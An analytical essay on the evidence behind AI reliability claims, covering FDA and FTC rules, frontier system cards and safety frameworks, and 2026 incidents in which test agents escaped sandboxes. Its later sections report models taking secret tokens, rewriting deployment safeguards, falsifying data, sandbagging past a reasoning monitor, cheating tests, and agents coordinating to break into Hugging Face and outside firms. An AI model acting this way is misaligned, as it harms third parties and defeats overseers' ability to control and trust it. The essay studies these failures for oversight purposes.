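A device with no suitable predecessor but only low or moderate risk can take the separate De Novo route. Most AI-enabled devices instead reach the market through substantial equivalence, as the Therac-25 did. The FDA may ask for test results for these devices, and makers of software that reads scans often report how many tumours or bleeds it finds. But the company mainly has to show that its product performs about as well as an older one. If nobody tested the older one thoroughly, the comparison is weak evidence of how often either fails.

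These requirements apply only if the software is a medical device. Congress excluded some software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as test results and discharge summaries.
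3. It supports a health professional's decisions and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA lists patient data reports and summaries among the functions that satisfy the third criterion. A tool that summarises written records for doctors will therefore probably not need FDA review if it also lets them see where each statement came from. In that case the FDA does not examine its hallucination rate, even if the vendor advertises one.

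Whether the FDA regulates a tool as a device depends more on the tool's inputs and the urgency of the decision than on how often the tool is wrong. Software that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings can escape enforcement, but software that analyses the scan itself is a device. The FDA will tolerate a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from ordinary data, but not one that predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. By the same reasoning, software that gives urgent sepsis warnings seems to be a device.

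The FDA treats urgent decisions differently because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the software's recommendations. That reasoning is sensible, but it also applies to many summaries, since a doctor with 20 patients uses them to avoid reading 20 records. The only way to find an omitted allergy is to open the record, so the fourth criterion assumes a check that the product is meant to make unnecessary. Linking each sentence to its source would help doctors catch invented statements, but not omissions.

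One argument against reviewing every documentation tool is that it might delay software that is better than what it replaces. Doctors' own notes contain errors too, and Asgari and colleagues refined their prompts and workflow and brought major errors below the rates that others had reported for human note-takers. The argument would be stronger if hospitals routinely measured the error rates of both the software and doctors' notes.

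The FDA's current guidance is looser than the 2022 version, which some critics thought went beyond the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* explains that under the old wording, software that gave a doctor one answer instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) points out that the agency has not explained how it will decide whether only one option is appropriate. The FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software in January 2026, the same week it revised the decision support guidance, according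 to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

The FDA recommends that vendors of exempt software describe their validation studies in plain language, including the patients they studied and any groups for whom performance is untested or varies greatly. A hospital could use that information to judge whether the results apply to its patients. But the guidance is not binding, and the FDA does not review the studies before the software goes on sale.

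### Validation and recalls

FDA review does not guarantee extensive clinical evidence either. Daniel Windecker and colleagues reported in JAMA Network Open in 2025 that the public summaries for 903 AI-enabled devices described a clinical performance study for only 56% of them and a randomised trial for just 12. Companies may have given the FDA more data, but hospitals cannot evaluate data that the summaries omit.

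Branden Lee and colleagues examined recalls among 950 such devices in JAMA Health Forum, also in 2025. Sixty of the devices, or about 6%, had 182 recalls between them, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. Recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation, which suggests that better testing might have caught some of the faults earlier. The 6% is not a failure rate, because a recall may concern a minor fault, and a device that few hospitals use may never be recalled, however often it is wrong.

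### Evidence before advertising

Software outside FDA oversight must still comply with advertising law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing in the United States, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on the harm a false claim could do and on what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement implies a particular level of proof, the company must already have it. By that standard, a vendor should have the 300,000 checked summaries, or equally good evidence, before it advertises an error rate below 1 in 100,000.

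The FTC applied the rule to Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, barely better than chance, and that the company had trained the underlying model only on academic writing. As with Epic's model, buyers could learn little about accuracy on one kind of input from a figure for another. The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making such claims unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must keep that evidence but does not have to publish it.

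The FTC has since retreated from some other AI cases, but it still appears to target false accuracy claims. In July 2025 the White House told it to review past orders that might unduly burden AI innovation, and in December it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool customers could use to generate fake customer reviews. But a month after the White House's instruction, the FTC finalised its order against Workado, which concerned the company's own claims about its product.

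Both the FTC's rule and the Texas agreement are easy for vendors to avoid, because they apply to what a company chooses to advertise. Pieces can avoid explaining how it calculates a hallucination rate by no longer advertising one.

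## Frontier AI releases: what system cards and safety frameworks commit developers to

Pieces Technologies advertised its error rate in a few words, but frontier AI developers publish far more about their products, mostly in system cards and frontier safety frameworks. A system card reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. A frontier safety framework is the developer's standing policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, contains dozens of test results, several of them unflattering.

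OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI decided that Astra was its first model to reach this level, and the framework then required safeguards even for use inside the company. The levels describe what a model can do, so a customer cannot infer from Astra's rating how often it will do something harmful.

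### What would show each claim false

OpenAI makes several kinds of claim about Astra, and some are much easier to refute than others:

| Kind of claim | What OpenAI said | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Test done | Four outside companies looked for ways around Astra's safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria | Proof that one of them did find one |
| Threshold not reached | Astra is below Critical in biology | Someone using Astra to do what the Critical definition describes |
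| Cannot rule out | In August, Astra might have been Critical in cybersecurity | Evidence available in August that ruled it out |
| Rated low | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's own coding work has "very low" prevalence | Nothing, unless OpenAI says what rate would no longer be low |
| Comparison | Astra is "better aligned" than its predecessor | Worse results than the predecessor on an agreed test |
| Measured rate | 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated tasks | A recount, or a repeat with a clearly different result |

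The claim about outside testers would stay true however many weaknesses other people found after release. OpenAI thinks every model of this type probably has some jailbreaks that work across many forbidden requests. Its automated search found new ones that got Astra to help develop attacks, and OpenAI then added protections against them. One part of that search used about 200,000 hours of computing (23 years on a single chip), which is a measure of effort, like AECL's 2,700 hours with the Therac-25.

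OpenAI relied on four tests to place Astra below Critical in biology. In one, Astra had to predict how well altered versions of a virus would assemble, and it scored 0.528, below the warning level of 0.600 that OpenAI had set. None of the other three results reached its warning level either. OpenAI calls these levels preliminary, and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

A larger problem is that OpenAI's tests, as the company acknowledges, give a lower bound on what a model can do, but showing that a model is below a threshold requires an upper bound. In one cybersecurity test, Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. That browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version.

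One success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks one. OpenAI's claim that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity therefore has firmer support than its claim that Astra is not Critical in biology. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, reported that it solved none of seven "Elite" challenges. With seven failures, the 95% upper bound on Astra's success rate at similar challenges is still 35%.

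OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) was less definite, stating only that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. A company could say this whether it thought the probability was 1% or 90%, and almost nothing could prove it wrong. But OpenAI treated its doubt as a reason for caution, tightening its controls on Astra and pausing internal work that did not yet comply with them.

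Most of the headline claims in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compare Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who does not know how often Sol misbehaves learns little from the claim that Astra does so half as often. The overview also says Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope, but it omits a British test, included in the full system card, in which Astra attacked targets outside its scope in 12% of runs.

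### A simulated deployment

OpenAI did publish the numbers behind one of its comparisons, which came from simulating how Astra would behave in everyday work:

1. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that people in the company had given to Codex, its coding agent.
2. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, then had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn.
3. When a model used a tool, another language model supplied the response and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace.
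4. An automated monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

Severity 3 means an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, although nobody had clearly allowed it to. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that stopped people from deploying unreviewed code.

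Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 0.1% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. The 95% interval for Astra's rate is about 4 to 9 flags per 10,000 tasks. If customers gave Astra a million such tasks a day, it would receive about 630 serious flags a day at the measured rate, which is hard to reconcile with "very low".

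Neither model received any severity-4 flags, which mark misbehaviour that is part of a broader plan. By the zero-failure formula, the 95% upper bound on Astra's rate of these flags is about 1 in 18,000 tasks.

This is a good way to look for rare failures, because the tasks come from real work and so approximate an operational profile. But the profile is of OpenAI's own staff, and the company warns against treating the result as a direct measure of safety elsewhere. The imitation was also imperfect. A language model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the one with Astra's simulated turn 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a perfect imitation. The bound also covers only what the monitor can detect.

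### Zeros and other rare failures

Several of Astra's best results are failure rates of zero. In one test, OpenAI gave each model extremely hard hacking puzzles and planted an unauthorised shortcut nearby. At the highest effort setting, Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. In simulated office work, Astra took destructive actions 0.0% of the time, but OpenAI's table of these results omits the number of trials, so readers cannot use it to calculate an upper bound on the true rate. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's caveats to explain that seeing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

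Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, reported that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research job, for a 95% interval of 0.10% to 0.27%. Apollo ran the same test on Sol only 100 times, which was enough to detect the behavior because Sol falsified labels in 36 of those runs. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. When the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate.

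Ten thousand runs are practical for a short task but not for one that lasts 29 hours. Kim and colleagues saved runs by sampling failure-prone inputs heavily, but that requires knowing how common such inputs are in real use. A tester could instead measure how often the worst prompts among a thousand cause failures, then project the failure rate of the worst among a million. Hydrologists estimate a once-in-a-century flood in a similar way, by fitting a curve to the largest floods in a shorter record. The projection works only if the untested prompts follow the same curve. Butler and Finelli's calculation about debugging needed a similar assumption about faults too rare to observe.

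### What the UK's AI Security Institute measured

The British government's AI Security Institute, or AISI, has measured how often models break the rules in cybersecurity tests. Three sets of results include enough detail to calculate an interval:

| Test | Runs with the behaviour | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Astra attacks outside targets in simulation, with no rule about the internet | 60 of 499 | 9% to 15% |
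| The same, with a more explicit rule against using the internet | 2 of 500 | 0.05% to 1.4% |
| Several models take unsanctioned action on the live internet | 10 of 122 | 4% to 15% |
| GPT-5.4 cheats in a cybersecurity test | 67 of 475 | 11% to 18% |

AISI tested Astra on difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated everything Astra could reach, so nobody was harmed. Astra's actions included inventing identities to deceive open-source developers and making genuine contributions to win their trust before submitting malicious code. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies.

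Ruling out the internet more explicitly cut the rate thirtyfold. Applying these results therefore requires knowing how users write their instructions. The overall rate would be about 1.6% if 1 in 10 such exercises lacked a clear rule, and about 6% if half did.

The 10 runs on the live internet came from a July 2026 evaluation in which agents targeted real people and organisations. OpenAI says AISI had turned on internet access and disabled the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally help block dangerous requests, to measure the model's underlying ability. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI stressed that these configurations were not commercially available. The 8% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary customers.

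It is also not a good estimate for any one model. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 runs, 17 involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts alone are not enough to compare how likely the models are to misbehave, because a single run could include several actions and each model's count depends on how many of the 122 runs it had.

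AISI's cheating figures come from tests with clear rules and an intended method of solution. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for five models, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. If AISI ran each model about 475 times, the gap between those two is too large to be explained by chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) could be due to chance.

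### Why rates may differ in ordinary use

Tests may not reveal everything a model can do. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions, and a score of 80% counts as a warning sign. Astra answered 63% correctly, but it refused or only partly answered many questions. When OpenAI counted those as correct, to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90%, above the warning level.

A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tested whether it would notice this by telling Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly. Because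 Astra was following instructions, the result does not show that it sandbags unprompted, but it does weaken every claim that Astra scored too low to reach a threshold.

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Apollo found that at the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 50.6% of samples. If a model behaved perfectly whenever it noticed the test, and noticed half the time, its failure rate in real use would be twice the measured rate. The true rate could be higher still if the model also noticed without mentioning it in its reasoning. Given this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

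The 12% figure could also be too high for the real world, because Astra may attack outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they are simulated. AISI is running further experiments to find out whether it does. In AISI's simulations, Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was fake, and sometimes identified real inaccuracies in it. AISI also points out that other developers' models have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their scope.

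Failure rates estimated from random samples are unreliable when someone is trying to cause a failure. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in OpenAI's internal tests. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts, which software can make in minutes. The attacker could then reuse the attack that worked, so the failure rate would no longer be 0.21%. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, down from 27.0% for Sol.

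Two testers can also get different rates for similar behaviour. In OpenAI's own biology test, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that a safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Some of the difference must come from definitions, because an answer that SecureBio did not count as a refusal may still be harmless.

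Developers may also have changed the product by the time people read the results. OpenAI added two more models to Astra's system card within three weeks of release, and a week later it added always-on agents that run on Astra. A rate measured on the last turn of a coding task may not apply to an agent that runs continuously.

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives a more troubling example from Google. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google told her group that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed the new version was safe to launch. A week after the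 update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gallagher takes as a sign that the updated Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. She describes an unusually clear commitment by xAI, which makes the Grok models. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. This benchmark compares a model's answers when a prompt gives it a reason to lie with its answers when asked neutrally.

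The limit is lenient, since it would allow xAI to release a model that lied in response to 499 out of 1,000 such prompts, though these prompts invite dishonesty in a way that most conversations don't. But it is a published constraint, because it includes a test, a number and a consequence, all of which an outsider can check.

One week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large. If the test had 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

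That reason has some merit, since programmers mostly want working code and MASK does not test code. But dishonesty matters in coding too. OpenAI tests whether Astra falsely reports that it has completed or verified work, and Gallagher argues that losing control of a model is more dangerous when it acts as an agent. If xAI wanted to exempt coding models, it should have said so in the framework, because an exemption announced after a model has failed the test could excuse any result.

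xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but places it just below the limit, which makes sense only if it measures dishonesty.) On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 49% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 46% to 52%. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 50%, xAI would have needed a score of about 47%. A company that sets a limit should therefore say whether the measured score or the upper bound has to meet it.

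Publishing the limit let outsiders see within a week that xAI had exceeded it, but did not stop the release.

### Commitments that companies reinterpret or withdraw

OpenAI avoided a similar conflict by disputing what its framework meant. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what developers and users intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure.

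Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if a model reached a certain capability and the company could not put the matching safeguards in place. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that promise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make such commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

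Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, gave another reason. He said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". When crossing a threshold would cost a company billions, its testers have a strong motive to find that the model has not crossed it. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But the Nimrod team, which also worked in an organisation that wanted a particular answer, classified the fire hazard as tolerable.

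Removing the penalty may well lead the company to test more honestly, but it also makes the results matter less. Letting people outside the company decide would preserve both the penalty and the honesty, provided their income did not depend on the company.

Safety frameworks sometimes constrain developers. OpenAI made a sacrifice when it paused non-compliant work on Astra under its own rules about Critical models. But a company that can change its policy at any time has committed only to following the current version.

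### The charge of unreasonable confidence

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five companies' frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They found that none of the frameworks stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or had a process for estimating it. The companies listed and planned for the dangers they could foresee, whereas engineers in mature industries assume they have probably missed something important.

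Collman and colleagues' best example is Anthropic's treatment of persuasion. Its framework acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". Collman and colleagues answer that a company could justify leaving out a danger by showing that its probability is below some figure, but a lack of understanding does not show that.

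Some of their other criticisms fit the Astra card less well. They accuse companies of treating test scores as a measure of a model's full ability, whereas OpenAI calls its scores a lower bound. They also accuse companies of overlooking dangers that tests miss, but OpenAI disclosed that its monitor failed to catch sandbagging.

Developers say the science does not yet support firm numbers, and the Singapore Consensus takes the same position. OpenAI says that even setting a warning level is difficult for three of its biology tests. Collman and colleagues want numbers anyway, even as guesses, because others can criticise a published guess and a wide range would honestly show how little anyone knows.

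The Therac-25 shows a danger in this proposal, because AECL's guesses looked like results and a hospital trusted them. A company's estimate that its next model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe would be an opinion that no feasible test could confirm. It could still be useful to know that one company's leaders believed 1% and another's believed 20%, as long as nobody mistook either figure for a bound on the probability of failure. Collman and colleagues should disclose their own estimate too. They think that artificial superintelligence would most likely lead to disaster and that this is clear without a formal assessment, but they do not give a probability.

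The developers' reply is a good reason not to publish a probability of catastrophe, but it does not explain why a company would publish a rate of 0.0% without the number of trials, which takes no new science to report. The reply also applies to favourable conclusions. OpenAI's leaders determined that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for public release. If the evidence is too weak to say how much risk remains, they need to explain how it showed that the risk was acceptable.

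### Safety cases for AI models

A developer can give that explanation in a safety case. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks. Under DeepMind's 2025 version, the company can put a model that reaches a dangerous capability level on general release only after an internal body judges its safety case adequate. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, support the idea but think that AI researchers have adopted the term and left out much of the method.

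Feakins and colleagues mainly object that these safety cases begin too late. Engineers in other industries start a safety case when they start designing, and use it to decide what to build. AI researchers have mostly written about arguments for releasing a finished model, which amount to saying that the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that people trust an aircraft engine because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, and that passing its tests is only part of the evidence.

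They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published template for a safety case, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Kelly complained about the same fault in conventional safety cases. The claim is also far too strong, because a set of failed attacks could at most bound the success rate of similar attacks.

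Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that developers should write safety cases at all, because he thinks they harm people's reasoning. He would rather developers focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. The Nimrod case lends some support to both sides, since the people who wrote it assumed the answer and failed to collect evidence that the RAF already had.

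The comparison with aircraft engines is limited because AI developers often discover what a change in training has done only by testing the model afterwards, whereas an engine designer can calculate how thickening a blade will affect its strength. For example, OpenAI did not set out to make Astra much better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and was still investigating the cause when it released the model. This ability makes the chain of thought less reliable for catching misbehaviour.

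OpenAI knows that the ability grew especially during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. A safety case that began with the design would have listed the loss of readable reasoning as a hazard and set a level at which someone had to decide whether to continue training. OpenAI now says it will not accept a further decline in readability beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It has not published the limit, so outsiders cannot tell when a model crosses it.

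## Agents that left their test environments in 2026: containment assumed and containment checked

AI developers test whether their models can break into computers, and they have to keep those models away from other people's computers during the tests. They can state this limit exactly, for example "nothing running in this test can reach the internet", and a single outside connection would disprove the statement. In July 2026, two companies disclosed that limits like this had failed. Agents run by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three other organisations.

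### The limit OpenAI thought it had

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, so safety depended heavily on the sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which the agents ran. OpenAI intended the sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and stop them from communicating with one another.

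Both limits had the same weak point, an internal server that OpenAI let the agents use to fetch software they needed to install. The server could connect to the internet, and the agents got it to make other connections for them. They also used it to leave each other messages. OpenAI correctly notes in its technical report that the agents had no direct internet access, but the limit needed to rule out indirect access too.

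OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company "had tested and validated this sandbox". OpenAI does not describe the tests or name anyone outside the company who checked the sandbox before the breach. The agents got out of the sandbox by combining previously unknown flaws in the server software.

### Fifty-five days

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
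|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | One team noticed at about this time, but the significance did not reach the people who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network, setting off an alert | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Found signs of a break-in, rebuilt the server and closed the routes it knew about |
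| 8 July | Reached the internet again, a day after testing resumed | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research network | Responded to a new alert, stopped the tests and connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach |

Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. By then the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories.

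OpenAI connected the agents with the breach 55 days after their first unintended internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of the signals. It already had software that scans models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests.

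### What METR could examine

OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

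OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a small chance of escape per agent mattered. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out by itself, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would escape. An agent that found a route could also post it for the rest, so hundreds could get out even at those odds.

OpenAI says that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that its customers get. If each agent's chance of escaping in the example fell to 1 in a million, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would escape would be about 2%. But OpenAI does not give the starting rate, so outsiders cannot calculate the real figure.

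The investigators were two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 long transcripts, too much to read themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they considered often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says the text points out any removal important to the conclusions. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, so the report is not evidence that they work.

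### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model entered real organisations' systems.

The tests used environments supplied by Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected. Both companies had relied on this isolation without properly verifying it. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between them and says neither knew about the connection. It acknowledges that carefully checking every internet route before testing would have helped.

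The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had found all three by the next day, so the problem had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company, gained access to several hundred rows of its data, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic thinks this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but rightly says that it would need more tests to be confident.

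The six runs amount to about 1 in 23,500, so an auditor who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of finding one. The auditor would have found the open connection in seconds by trying to load an outside website from one of the misconfigured machines.

### Pauses and tighter controls

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review began. OpenAI stopped training and running the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach on 25 July. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tightened network restrictions, removed vulnerable shared services and extended its monitoring. The monitoring adds an estimated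 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

OpenAI also set time limits for its responders. The monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An escaped agent could have an hour or more before staff pause it. That would have been soon enough in July, when more than 30 hours passed between the escape and the Hugging Face breach, but a faster agent would leave less time.

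On 20 September a model in training reached the internet through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The network barrier had failed again after weeks of strengthening, but monitoring detected the breach much sooner than in July, when 11 days passed between the renewed internet access and the alert that exposed it. This time the alert came within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

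OpenAI also replayed the July records through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape. The September result is better evidence, because OpenAI had spent weeks studying the July behaviour and used what it learned to improve its monitors. But catching one real escape does not show how many the system would miss, and an escape that nobody detected would not appear in the record.

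Not all delays and cancellations were responses to the breaches. Anthropic postponed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks but said the decision was independent of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, it was less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and sometimes went ahead without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

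### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

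The proposal partly answers the complaint that AI developers start their safety cases only when a model is finished. But it covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. The newspaper describes most of the technical guidelines below, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes the rules on vetoes and unanswered alerts. Each guideline contains something a company could state as a limit and something it would still have to judge:

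| Guideline | What would show a failure | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Use models from the training run to attack the sandbox and every service they can touch | A connection from inside the sandbox to the internet | How hard to try before concluding that there is no way out |
| Keep agents' transcripts in storage that prevents changes | Someone alters a stored transcript | Whether the transcript was accurate to begin with |
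| Pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time | A test alert goes unanswered and the run continues | Which alerts are serious |
| Monitor live and catch nearly all misaligned actions | The monitor misses too many planted examples | How many misses are acceptable, and whether the examples are realistic |
| Set a blocking threshold for how often models recognise tests | A run continues with a rate above the threshold | Where to set the threshold |
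| Give several senior managers a veto | A run goes ahead despite a veto | Whether the evidence justifies approval |

Several of these limits can't be tested without a number. OpenAI has since given one for a related control, saying it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. If 300 realistic drills all met that time, OpenAI could be 95% confident that the control is late less than 1% of the time.

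Giving each reviewer a veto is a good idea because one doubtful reviewer could stop a training run without persuading the others. The reviewers would include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI also wants safety to count in the performance reviews of the managers who run the training. But all these people work for the company that loses money when training stops, so their assessment is not independent.

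### Adoption and outside checks

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. Outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's network, but they might notice an agent entering their own. Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion that way, but victims may notice nothing, as with the organisations that Anthropic's models entered.

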